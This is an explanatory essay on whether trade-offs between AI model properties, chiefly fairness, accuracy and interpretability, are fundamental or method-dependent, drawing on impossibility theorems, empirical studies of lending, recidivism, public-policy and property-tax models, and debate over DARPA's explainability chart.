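# Method-dependent and fundamental trade-offs between AI model properties, and how regulation treats them

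## What makes a trade-off fundamental or contingent?

Two properties of an AI model trade off when improving the model's score on one lowers the best score it can attain on the other. Researchers have reported many such trade-offs. A credit-scoring model that treats two groups more alike may predict repayment less well. A chatbot trained to avoid harmful answers may refuse harmless questions, and noise added to protect the people in a training set may obscure the patterns the model should learn. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) found published conflicts between every pair of five properties (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the ability to report uncertainty). Cresswell searched only for conflicts, so the results show that they are easy to find but not how many a better method would remove.

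A trade-off is fundamental if no method can remove it under stated assumptions, which is normally established by a theorem. A contingent, or method-dependent, trade-off depends on current methods, data, models or computing power, and can shrink or vanish when they change. The difference matters because standards, official guidance and court cases now refer to trade-offs. A regulator who mistakes a contingent trade-off for a fundamental one may keep excusing a harm that developers could now avoid, while one who makes the opposite mistake writes a rule that nobody can comply with.

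### A formal definition

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, define a trade-off between two metrics A and B as follows:

$$\sup_{h \in H:\ B(h) \le b} A(h) \;<\; \sup_{h \in H} A(h) \quad \text{for some } b < \sup_{h \in H} B(h)$$

Here H is a class of models, A is a score where higher is better, and B is a loss where lower is better. "Sup" is the highest value that models in the class reach or come arbitrarily close to. The left side is the best A among models whose B is at most b, and the right side is the best A with no cap on B. If the left side is smaller, capping B at b lowers the best A. For a lender, H might be all scoring formulas of a certain type, A their accuracy, and B the gap in error rates between two groups of applicants.

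The definition is satisfied if the inequality holds for at least one cap. A lender may therefore face a trade-off when it requires a gap of zero but not when it allows a gap of three points. The trade-off is fundamental if the inequality holds when H contains every model possible under the stated assumptions, and contingent if it holds only when H is limited to the models that current methods can produce.

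The philosopher of science Fazelpour (2024) describes the same thing with sets in *Disciplining Deliberation*. One set contains all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best, and the other contains all the models that satisfy the extra constraint, such as a cap on the gap. If the two sets overlap, the constraint lowers the best achievable accuracy by no more than that margin. Mathematically, the best model that satisfies the constraint cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, but it may well be equally accurate. Models with nearly the same accuracy often differ a good deal in other respects, so Fazelpour calls it a mistake to assume in advance that a fairness or interpretability constraint must substantially reduce accuracy.

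### True and observed frontiers

Each model is a point on a plot with accuracy on one axis and the gap between groups on the other. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both properties and better on one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier. Moving along this frontier improves one property only by worsening the other.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines the true frontier between fairness and accuracy as the best accuracy that any classifier could reach under a given limit on unfairness, with unlimited data and computing power. Nobody can train every possible classifier, so in practice researchers use an observed frontier. The usual method, described in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025), is to train many models, push each towards a different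 balance of performance and fairness, plot the results and join the outermost points. The resulting curve holds for models of roughly the same size, trained on roughly the same amount of data. Cen and colleagues therefore propose a formula for extrapolating from as few as seven small models to a large one, which they have so far tried on synthetic data.

Every point on an observed frontier is a model that somebody has built, so the true frontier must be at least as good. The gap between the two depends partly on the amount of data. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) points out that computing the true frontier exactly would take infinite data, and that a model fitted to a finite sample falls short of its target point on that frontier. In the setting the paper analyses, its bound on this shortfall shrinks with the square root of each group's sample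 size, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data from each group.

Researchers can also misplace the frontier by considering too narrow a family of models. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) worked out the frontier for yes-or-no decisions over all possible decision rules. Its location depends on the population, on what the decision-maker and the people concerned stand to gain or lose, and on the fairness score, but not on the design of the algorithm. Some earlier studies had allowed only rules that accept everyone above a cut-off. Wilms and Heitz found that, under certain fairness scores, the best rule for a group instead accepts people below a cut-off, so less promising candidates are accepted ahead of more promising ones. Few institutions would want to defend such a rule in public, but its existence means that researchers cannot tell from a restricted family's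 frontier whether a fairer model with the same performance exists.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender has two models. Model A is 90% accurate and has a 10-point gap in error rates between two groups. Model B is 86% accurate with a 2-point gap. The lender tells its regulator that narrowing the gap requires giving up four points of accuracy. A year later, another team builds model C, which is 91% accurate with a 3-point gap.

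| Model | Accuracy | Gap between groups | On the frontier before C? | On the frontier after C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 points | Yes | No |
| B | 86% | 2 points | Yes | Yes |
| C | 91% | 3 points | not yet built | Yes |

C dominates A, being both more accurate and more even-handed, so A drops off the frontier. The lender's statement was a correct description of two models and a wrong description of what was possible: seven of the eight points of gap could go with a gain in accuracy. (With real data, an evaluator would also have to test whether differences this small exceed the noise.)

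A conflict remains between B and C. Anyone who insists on a 2-point gap must use B and accept 86% accuracy, giving up five points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point. A 2-point cap used to lower accuracy by four points and now lowers it by five, but only because the best uncapped model has improved, which leaves nobody worse off. A "cost of fairness" measured from the most accurate model available can therefore grow while the lender's choices get better, and the figure means little without the whole frontier. It is also still unclear whether the remaining trade-off is fundamental, because a model D with 91% accuracy and a 2-point gap may or may not be possible.

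### Four sources of a trade-off

The question of why nobody had built C before also arises for real models. Image classifiers fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, and in 2018 no known training method prevented this. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not found the right algorithm yet. With some regrouping and the choice of metric added, the list applies to trade-offs in general.

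Some conflicts come from logic or arithmetic. Differential privacy, in the standard definition that Cresswell sets out, limits how much a training procedure's output may depend on any one person's record. If the allowance is zero, the output must follow the same probabilities with or without any given record. Adding and removing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so these probabilities must be the same for all datasets, and the model learns nothing from the data. No future algorithm can avoid this. The argument doesn't settle how much a model can learn with a small positive allowance, which is the case developers care about. The impossibility theorems for fairness, which the next section explains, are also conflicts of this kind.

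A trade-off caused by limited information in the data is fundamental for a developer who has to take the dataset as given, but contingent for one who can collect the missing information. Wang and colleagues took two widely used datasets, one for predicting income and one for predicting whether defendants reoffend, and erased entries at random. They erased each entry with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for one group and always 10% for the other. As the gap between the two erasure rates widened, their estimate of the true frontier fell. An algorithm restricted to the damaged data cannot recover that loss, but a developer can by collecting the missing entries.

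Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) study the role of inputs theoretically in *Algorithm Design*. They call a set of inputs group-balanced if each group's best algorithm makes fewer errors on that group than on the other. Fairness can never justify raising both groups' errors to narrow the gap between them when inputs are group-balanced, because a better option is attainable, though it sometimes can with other inputs. They also prove that letting the algorithm see group membership reduces the worse-off group's error, whatever balance the designer prefers. The law may not permit this, since Fallah and colleagues note that US lending law is commonly read as ruling out separate models for separate groups. A statute can therefore be part of what limits the information an algorithm uses.

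Limited methods or computing power can prevent a model from being found even when there is enough data. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a simple rule is accurate and a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier, yet no efficient algorithm that learns from averages over the data can find it. Most known algorithms learn this way, and the trade-off is fundamental relative to this type of algorithm. The task is artificial, though, and whether recognising photographs resembles it is an open question. Bubeck and colleagues also argued that a shortage of data was unlikely to be the reason robust models are missing, since under a common assumption about the data, a robust classifier, if one exists, takes relatively few examples to identify. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) later described a setting where a robust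 classifier exists but learning it takes an exponential amount of data. The two results are compatible because they concern different settings, so the reason a robust model is missing may depend on the setting.

Finally, the choice of metric can create or remove a trade-off. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) analyzes mathematically how far any classifier can resist an attacker. The limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures the size of a change to the input, and the paper calls its title question "ill-posed".

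The lender's three models show how this works for fairness. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the same group fares worse under every model. Then A errs on 5% of one group and 15% of the other, B on 13% and 15%, and C on 7.5% and 10.5%. B has a smaller gap than A only because it raises the better-off group's error, while the other group's error stays at 15%. C has a lower average error and a smaller gap than A, but it raises the better-off group's error from 5% to 7.5%. Liang and colleagues count one outcome as better than another only if it improves each group's error as well as the gap, so C does not dominate A, and A returns to the frontier. Moving from C to B raises both groups' errors to narrow the gap by one point, and fairness cannot justify that when the inputs are group-balanced.

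Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose changing the requirements themselves. They treat each desirable property as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay stable under some change: fairness when a protected attribute changes, privacy when one record enters or leaves the training data, robustness when the environment shifts. Accuracy on the original data, by contrast, improves with any signal that happens to predict the outcome. They would use a model of cause and effect to block only the unacceptable routes by which, say, sex affects a prediction, and keep legitimate ones, such as a disease risk that differs between the sexes. This may well be a better requirement, but the original two metrics conflict as much as before, and the developer avoids that conflict only by no longer requiring both.

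### Counterexamples and failed attempts

The claim that no model can keep the gap to 3 points at 90% accuracy covers all models, so model C alone refutes it. Even a thousand failed attempts to build C would not have proved the claim. Cresswell makes a similar point about privacy. An attack that fails to extract private data from a model does not show that the model is safe, because a stronger attack might succeed.

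Failures can still be informative, especially when people have tried many different methods, but they can't show where the limit is. Wang and colleagues cite a survey that counted nearly 400 algorithms for making models fairer. Comparing these algorithms with one another could not show how much room for improvement was left, because each gives only a lower bound on the true frontier. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated an upper bound and found that the best existing methods came close to it on standard datasets. A cleverer algorithm could therefore gain little on those datasets and fairness measures. They trained and tested on the same full dataset to remove sampling error, so the result concerns the limit in principle, and a model facing new applicants would do somewhat worse.

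A theorem can settle a question that experiments cannot, but only under its assumptions. Bubeck and colleagues discuss a proof that no classifier can resist small alterations if images come from a certain smooth random process. People, however, recognise most images correctly, and tiny changes seldom fool them. Prach and Lampert likewise cite human vision as evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible. Since the proof is sound, real images probably do not come from a process as smooth as it assumes. Human vision shows that an accurate and robust classifier can exist, but not that anyone can train one from a given set of photographs on present computers.

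### Metrics and the values behind them

Fazelpour argues, for at least three reasons, that even a fundamental trade-off between two metrics does not imply that society must choose between the values the metrics stand for. Many writers on AI policy assume that it does.

A metric may be a poor measure of the value it is meant to capture. One healthcare algorithm, for example, used patients' spending as a stand-in for their medical need. Spending was an especially unreliable guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model could predict spending accurately and still serve those patients badly. A better target can improve both fairness and accuracy in predicting medical need, which is what the hospital cares about. The same change would look like a sacrifice of accuracy for fairness if accuracy were still measured against spending.

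A model is also often only one part of a decision. Doctors and social workers combine its output with their own knowledge, and they can make more accurate decisions with a slightly less accurate model that they understand than with a more accurate one that they misread or distrust.

A policy that improves a fairness metric on a test set can make outcomes less fair over time. For example, a lender may equalise approval rates by granting loans to people who cannot repay them. The defaults then damage those borrowers' credit records and may widen the gap that the policy was supposed to close.

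Fazelpour argues that these things can happen but does not estimate how often they do. Anyone who uses these arguments still has to show that, in their case, the metric is a bad proxy or the people using the model make up for its weaknesses. Conflicts between values also remain. For example, involving more of the affected people in a system's design can improve its decisions but also delay them.

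## Does making a model fairer make it less accurate?

The answer depends on what the model has to equalise. A lender could aim for equal approval rates across groups, equal error rates, or equal default rates among approved loans, and researchers have defined metrics for dozens of these aims. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome that the model predicts, such as defaulting on a loan. When base rates differ between groups, theorems show that some of these aims conflict with each other and that equal approval rates rule out perfect accuracy. But people often assume these theorems apply more widely than they do. In some experiments on real decisions, making a model fairer barely reduced its accuracy, and in others a single change made the model both fairer and more accurate.

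### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

One of the theorems grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of the people who received one went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disparity ProPublica found is a consequence of the property Northpointe defended. For any yes-or-no prediction,

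$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

Here p is the group's base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, a model with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 catches 350 of the 500 people who will reoffend. Those 350 are 70% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in all. It wrongly flags 150, or 30% of the 500 who will not reoffend. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, the same PPV and FNR mean that the model catches 210 of the 300 who will reoffend and flags 300 people in all. It wrongly flags 90, or about 13% of the 700 who will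 not reoffend. Once the base rates, the PPV and the FNR are fixed, further training cannot make these two false positive rates equal.

Chouldechova used records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose base rates of reoffending were 51% and 39%. If PPV and FNR had been equal across the groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, and by the identity a lower FNR means a higher FPR.

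The conflict arises whenever base rates differ and the model sometimes raises a false alarm, but its size depends on how good the model is. Raising the PPV from 0.7 to 0.95 lowers the two false positive rates in the example to 3.7% and 1.6%, which shrinks the gap from 17 percentage points to 2. The trade-off is therefore fundamental for any imperfect model, but developers can make it much smaller by improving the model's predictions.

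Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who get a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
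- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and y the average score of its members with it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, then p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1).

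The theorem holds for any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, and even for a tool that uses the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of recorded characteristics. When base rates are equal, scores can meet all three conditions without being useful. For example, giving everybody the same score can meet them, but does not help a judge distinguish between people.

### Equal selection rates

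The two theorems above set fairness metrics against each other, and neither puts a price on fairness in terms of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, did that for demographic parity, the requirement that a model select the same share of each group. If selection rates are equal, then

$$Err_0 + Err_1 \ge |p_0 - p_1|$$

where Err is the error rate within each group and p is again the base rate. Suppose that 50% of one group and 30% of another qualify for a loan, and the lender approves 40% of each. It must be wrong about at least 10% of each group. Any other common approval rate moves errors from one group to the other without bringing the total below 20%, so at least one group always has an error rate of 10% or more. The proof assumes a yes-or-no outcome, takes the recorded outcomes as correct, and counts both groups' error rates equally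 whatever the groups' sizes. If the lender may let the approval rates differ by some amount, the minimum falls by the same amount.

This minimum can be lower than the errors a model makes anyway. Zhao and Gordon used a standard dataset from the 1994 US census to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn that much, so a model that selects men and women at equal rates must have error rates for the two groups that add up to at least 19.7%. A neural network with no fairness constraint had error rates that added up to 27.5%. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that selects men and women at equal rates and has a lower total than that network.

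Zhao and Gordon tried a method that reduced accuracy. They added a second network to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal representation, and they penalised the first network when sex was easy to predict.

| Weight of the penalty | Gap in selection rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.9 points | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

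Most of the gap in selection rates closed with a loss of less than one point of accuracy, but closing the last 0.4 points lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would greatly overstate the accuracy lost in reaching nearly equal selection. These results come from a single method on a single dataset.

### What small tolerances change

An agency may not need error rates to match exactly, and a gap of a few points may be acceptable. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked how much room such tolerances create. They began with the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy. If each may differ between groups by at most γ, and the base rates differ by ε, the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that can meet the three limits is

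$$\frac{4\gamma}{\varepsilon} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

as long as γ is at most half of ε. With base rates 20 points apart, a tolerance of one point leaves 19% of the pairs available, and a tolerance of five points leaves 75%.

No such formula is available when PPV replaces accuracy, so Bell and colleagues divided each metric into steps of one percentage point and counted by computer the workable combinations across all base rates. They found 3,640 with zero tolerance, all at equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, workable combinations were plentiful wherever base rates differed by less than 20 points, and Bell and colleagues report that differences of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

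Some models fail even when small differences between groups are allowed. In the worked example above, with base rates of 50% and 30%, suppose that PPV and the false negative rate may each differ by five points around their old values. Even if those differences are chosen to bring the false positive rates as close together as possible, the rates are still about 26% and 15%. A better model can keep all three differences within five points. PPVs of 85% and 80%, with false negative rates of 35% and 30%, give false positive rates of about 11.5% and 7.5%. This is consistent with the approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, under which a nearly fair score requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But "nearly" can be a loose requirement, since the better model meets these limits with base rates 20 points apart and many prediction errors.

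Bell and colleagues then looked for fair selections in five real datasets with 16 prediction tasks. For each task, an optimisation program searched for a list of people that kept all three metrics within tolerance and was as precise as a list made without those limits. Precision was capped at 70%. Lists of any length worked for predicting employment in New York across four racial groups. For predicting early diabetes in a Bangladeshi hospital's data, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, only lists covering 5% to 10% of the patients worked. No list worked for a Ukrainian school exam on which the base rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys. That gap is only seven percentage points, but workable combinations are scarcer when base rates are far from 50%.

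This experiment is limited because the program could see the true outcomes. It shows that a fair list is mathematically possible, but a model that has only the applicants' characteristics may be unable to find it. Dividing people into finer groups also leaves less room for a fair list. Bell and colleagues proved that base rates differ at least as much when people are split by race and sex together as when they are split by either alone.

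### Deciding whom to help

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) did use trained models in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four problems in which a programme can help only a limited number of people or places, so the model is used to produce a short list. Three came from their own projects with public agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a US charity that raises money for classrooms.

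| Problem | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | A return to jail within a year | Racial and ethnic groups |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | A serious safety violation | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Support for school students in El Salvador | Dropping out | Students much older than their classmates, and the rest |
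| Help with classroom fundraising in the US | A project that misses its funding goal | High-poverty and other schools |

They measured accuracy by precision (also called PPV), the share of the list that really has the predicted outcome. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' recall, the share of people in need who make it onto the list (one minus the FNR). They trained many models of several standard types, then gave each group its own cut-off score, chosen to equalize recall while keeping the list the same length. They set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period's, as an agency would have to do.

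Without the adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people in the Kansas problem, and the disparity reached 250% among the Salvadoran students. The adjustment substantially reduced the disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every problem. None of the four changes in precision was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.47 to 0.84). This doesn't prove that no precision was lost, since a small study can miss a real difference, but the measured changes suggest that any loss was too small to matter to these programmes.

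To equalise recall, the agency takes some people from one group off the bottom of the list and adds people from another group who had just missed it. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that these swaps reduce precision only slightly because, on a short list, people on both sides of the cut-off have similar chances of needing help. They expect larger losses when a programme can reach many people or when the data are much less predictive for one group. In the Kansas data, though, precision stayed about the same at every list length they tried.

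This result is limited because the study equalised only recall and covered programmes that hand out help, where the main worry is overlooking someone in need. Bail decisions raise the opposite worry, that people will be wrongly flagged. The method also uses group membership to make decisions, which the law may not allow in lending. Still, the results on the four problems refute the general claim that a large reduction in disparity requires a noticeable loss of accuracy.

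### Property taxes

Rodolfa and colleagues kept the data fixed and added a fairness requirement. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) instead added data without requiring fairness. US counties tax homes according to an official's estimate of each home's market value. These assessments tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay more than their share. Economists call such a tax regressive. Smith and colleagues collected data on 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties, and found that 98% of those counties had regressive assessments.

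Much of this unfairness comes from ignorance. An assessor who knows little about individual homes will place most of them near the county average, which overvalues the cheap ones and undervalues the expensive ones. Better information should therefore help with accuracy and fairness together, though it does not have to. For one pair of metrics, Smith and colleagues derived how fairness changes when model B replaces model A:

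$$Fairness_B - Fairness_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Var_B - Var_A) + (Bias_A^2 - Bias_B^2) + (MSE_A - MSE_B)\right]$$

Var is the variance of the predicted prices, Bias is the average error, and MSE is the mean squared error, which measures accuracy. If the average error stays the same, a more accurate model is also fairer unless the variance of its predictions falls enough to outweigh the gain in accuracy.

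Smith and colleagues ran two experiments, training models on earlier sales and testing them on the latest year's. The first compared a model that used three facts about each home with one that also used up to twelve others, in 2,059 counties. Accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. The second experiment added public census data about neighbourhoods to the actual assessments of 1,619 counties, all in states without legal caps on assessment increases. Both properties changed significantly in 238 counties, improving together in 229 and moving in opposite directions in nine.

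These shares (99.9% and 96%) leave out the counties where at least one of the changes was not significant, which were the majority in both experiments. Across all counties in the census experiment, about 14% had a demonstrable gain in both fairness and accuracy. The experiments also started from assessments that could be improved a lot. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off could still appear in a county whose models are already close to the best possible. In the terms of the previous section, most counties are well below the frontier, and the experiments don't show the frontier's shape.

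Property tax is another case where greater accuracy can reduce fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal usually corrects an assessment that was too high. If those corrections go mostly to expensive homes, assessments become more accurate overall but also more regressive.

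### Accuracy measured on biased data

A sale price is a fairly direct record of what a home is worth, but many models predict outcomes whose records are open to dispute. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, point out that accuracy usually means agreement with recorded labels. If past lenders marked creditworthy Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that corrects those judgements will appear less accurate than one that repeats them.

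This is part of a wider criticism of researchers who call the trade-off "inherent". Cooper and Abrams argue that most of them infer the trade-off from experiments and then assume it in their work, by treating the design of a fair model as choosing a point on a curve. The same researchers write about the "cost of fairness" but seldom about the cost of accuracy, so only fairness seems to need a justification. The criticism does not affect the theorems, which hold however the problem is described. It does apply to studies that report a loss of accuracy without considering whether the labels are a suitable standard for measuring it.

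*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) treats bias as a problem in the inputs instead of the labels. For instance, a test score may be a noisier measure of ability for people who had fewer chances to prepare, which makes it harder to tell qualified members of that group from unqualified ones. Dutta and colleagues proved that in this situation, adjusting the best classifier to equalise false negative rates makes it less accurate for at least one group. They also proved that an ideal dataset always exists on which the same adjusted classifier is both fair and as accurate as possible.

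The second result guarantees only that such ideal data exist mathematically, not that they describe the real population. Its proof also assumes that ability and fairness do not conflict underneath the noisy measurements. The paper's more practical result is a condition under which collecting additional features makes the disadvantaged group easier to classify, which would reduce the trade-off on real data.

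Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, 2025) try to construct the ideal data. They build on work by Wick and colleagues, who simulated fair labels for a test set and found that fairness and accuracy then rose together. Leininger and colleagues define a fair world as one where the protected attribute, such as race, has no causal effect on the outcome. Base rates in that world are equal, so the impossibility theorems no longer apply. Their methods approximate this world by changing the records of the disadvantaged group. One method moves a person at the 30th percentile of their own group's debt ratios to the 30th percentile of the other group's.

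They tested this on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders had approved 68% of white and 49% of Black applicants. On the original data, the model's approval rates differed by 19 points between the groups. After the changes, the gaps in approval rates, error rates and predictive value were all below three points. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one, fell only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.712 or 0.713, depending on the method.

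But the two AUC figures come from different tests. The later tests measure how well the model predicts approvals in the altered records, and nobody can observe whether those records are right. When Leininger and colleagues tested progressively fairer models on the original records, the usual trade-off appeared. Their approach resolves the trade-off only for someone who accepts that the whole difference in base rates comes from discrimination or flawed data collection. They state this premise openly, but the mortgage data cannot confirm it. The original records also don't show who would have repaid, because loan approval is the lender's decision.

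### The trade-off as an external constraint

Poe and El Mestari reject this argument in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They hold that the trade-off is a fact about the population and that researchers cannot remove it by describing it differently. They argue that if groups really differ in the outcome, a good model trained on a representative sample will reproduce the difference, and making its outputs more alike across groups will make some of them wrong. They cite a proof by Menon and Williamson that a yes-or-no classifier can reach maximum accuracy and maximum fairness together only if the outcome is statistically independent of the protected attribute.

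Poe and El Mestari also object to the word "bias". In statistics it means a departure from the true value, while in fairness research it often means a departure from equality between groups. Someone who switches between these meanings can call a true figure biased because they dislike it. Poe and El Mestari do not argue against equal outcomes, but they want anyone who chooses them to say openly what is being given up.

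They also respond to the opposing evidence. If a fairness constraint improves accuracy, they argue, either the sample was unrepresentative or the groups did not differ to begin with. In their view, Dutta and colleagues' proposal to collect more features assumes that disparities must come from errors. They accept that an inaccurate model can add disparities of its own and that better modelling can remove those, so the later property-tax results do not contradict them.

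Poe and El Mestari's position is strong where the requirement is equal selection rates and the labels are sound, the case that Zhao and Gordon's bound covers. It is weaker as a claim about fairness in general, because they treat every fairness metric as a demand for similar outcomes, yet a model can have equal error rates while selecting very different shares of two groups. Their theoretical argument also doesn't establish the size of the accuracy loss, which was negligible in the four problems Rodolfa and colleagues studied. In their own experiment, Poe and El Mestari applied published fairness methods to three synthetic datasets and measured how much the data changed, but they gave no accuracy figures for models trained on the altered data.

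Much of the remaining disagreement is about why base rates differ, which has to be settled empirically for each dataset. Such evidence was available for the healthcare algorithm in the previous section, which used spending as a stand-in for medical need. Without it, the claim that biased labels explain a trade-off and the claim that the labels are sound are both only hypotheses.

### Which fairness metrics conflict with accuracy?

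A useful test of a fairness metric is whether a perfect model would satisfy it when base rates differ. A perfect model selects exactly the people who have the outcome, so it selects a larger share of the group with the higher base rate and fails demographic parity. It does equalize error rates (at zero) and PPV (at 100%) across groups, because it makes no errors. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) draws this contrast between demographic parity and accuracy parity, which requires both groups to have the same overall error rate.

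| What must be equal across groups | Would a perfect model satisfy it? | Conflict with accuracy when base rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | No | Fundamental: total error has a minimum above zero |
| Recall, or both error rates | Yes | Contingent: depends on how well the data predict for each group |
| Overall error rate | Yes | Contingent, for the same reason |
| PPV or calibration | Yes | Contingent |
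| PPV and both error rates | Yes | An imperfect model that raises false alarms cannot satisfy all three exactly |

Dai and Xiao reach a similar conclusion from the published evidence. Requiring predictions to be independent of group membership tends to reduce accuracy, while requiring equal error rates, calibration or some metrics based on cause and effect often reduces it little or not at all. They cite Hardt and colleagues, who equalised error rates by adjusting a finished model's outputs, with negligible loss of accuracy.

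Making a model fairer often makes it less accurate, but the evidence doesn't show that it always does. Real models make mistakes, and if the data are less informative about one group than the other, equalizing error rates can greatly reduce accuracy. The lender's model B in the previous section had a small gap only because it made more mistakes about the better-off group. A lender that can get better information about the worse-off group, such as rent payment records for people without a credit history, may be able to narrow the gap without adding those mistakes.

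## Does making a model interpretable make it less accurate?

For data that fit in a table, such as loan applications or court records, an interpretable model usually loses little accuracy and sometimes none. For images, speech and language, nobody has built a model that a person can read through and that performs as well as a large neural network. People often overlook this difference and assume that more accurate models must always be harder to understand.

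### The DARPA chart

The best-known picture of this rule comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed it to researchers considering applying for funding from a new programme. The chart plots prediction accuracy against explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees are at the explainable but inaccurate end, with about a dozen other techniques between them.

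The chart was not based on data. Gunning labelled it "notional", and neither axis has units. The programme's call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserts "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability but cites no measurements of it. Three years later, Gunning and Aha wrote more cautiously in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that there "seems to be" such a tension, and again called the chart notional. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* also labels the chart notional and dates the techniques on it to "circa 2016".

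DARPA described the trade-off as "inherent" but did not treat it as fundamental. It was paying researchers to make models more explainable while keeping their accuracy high, which would be pointless if no method could do so. When the programme ended in 2021, its managers reported some evidence that explainability can improve performance, because training a model to explain its answers gives it more to learn from, though they said this may not always happen.

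### Interpretable models and added explanations

A developer can make a model's decisions understandable in two ways. One is to build an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, whose workings a person can follow. The other is to build an opaque model, often called a black box, and explain its decisions afterwards, often with a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

An explanation added after a model is trained leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but the explanation may be wrong. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it has to be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about one case in ten, and the person reading it can't tell which.

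An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but be wrong about how the model works. Most models for predicting reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race, an imitation model could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule based on race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake in part of its analysis of COMPAS, the risk tool discussed in the previous section. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and inferred that COMPAS itself depended on race.

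Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) reply in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that Rudin's objection is strongest against methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. Other methods use the model's internal structure, and researchers can test whether their explanations are faithful. One such test covered methods that highlight the parts of an image a network relied on, and some passed while others failed. Crook and colleagues add that an incomplete explanation can still expose a fault, for example by showing that a classifier relies on something irrelevant in the picture.

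### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

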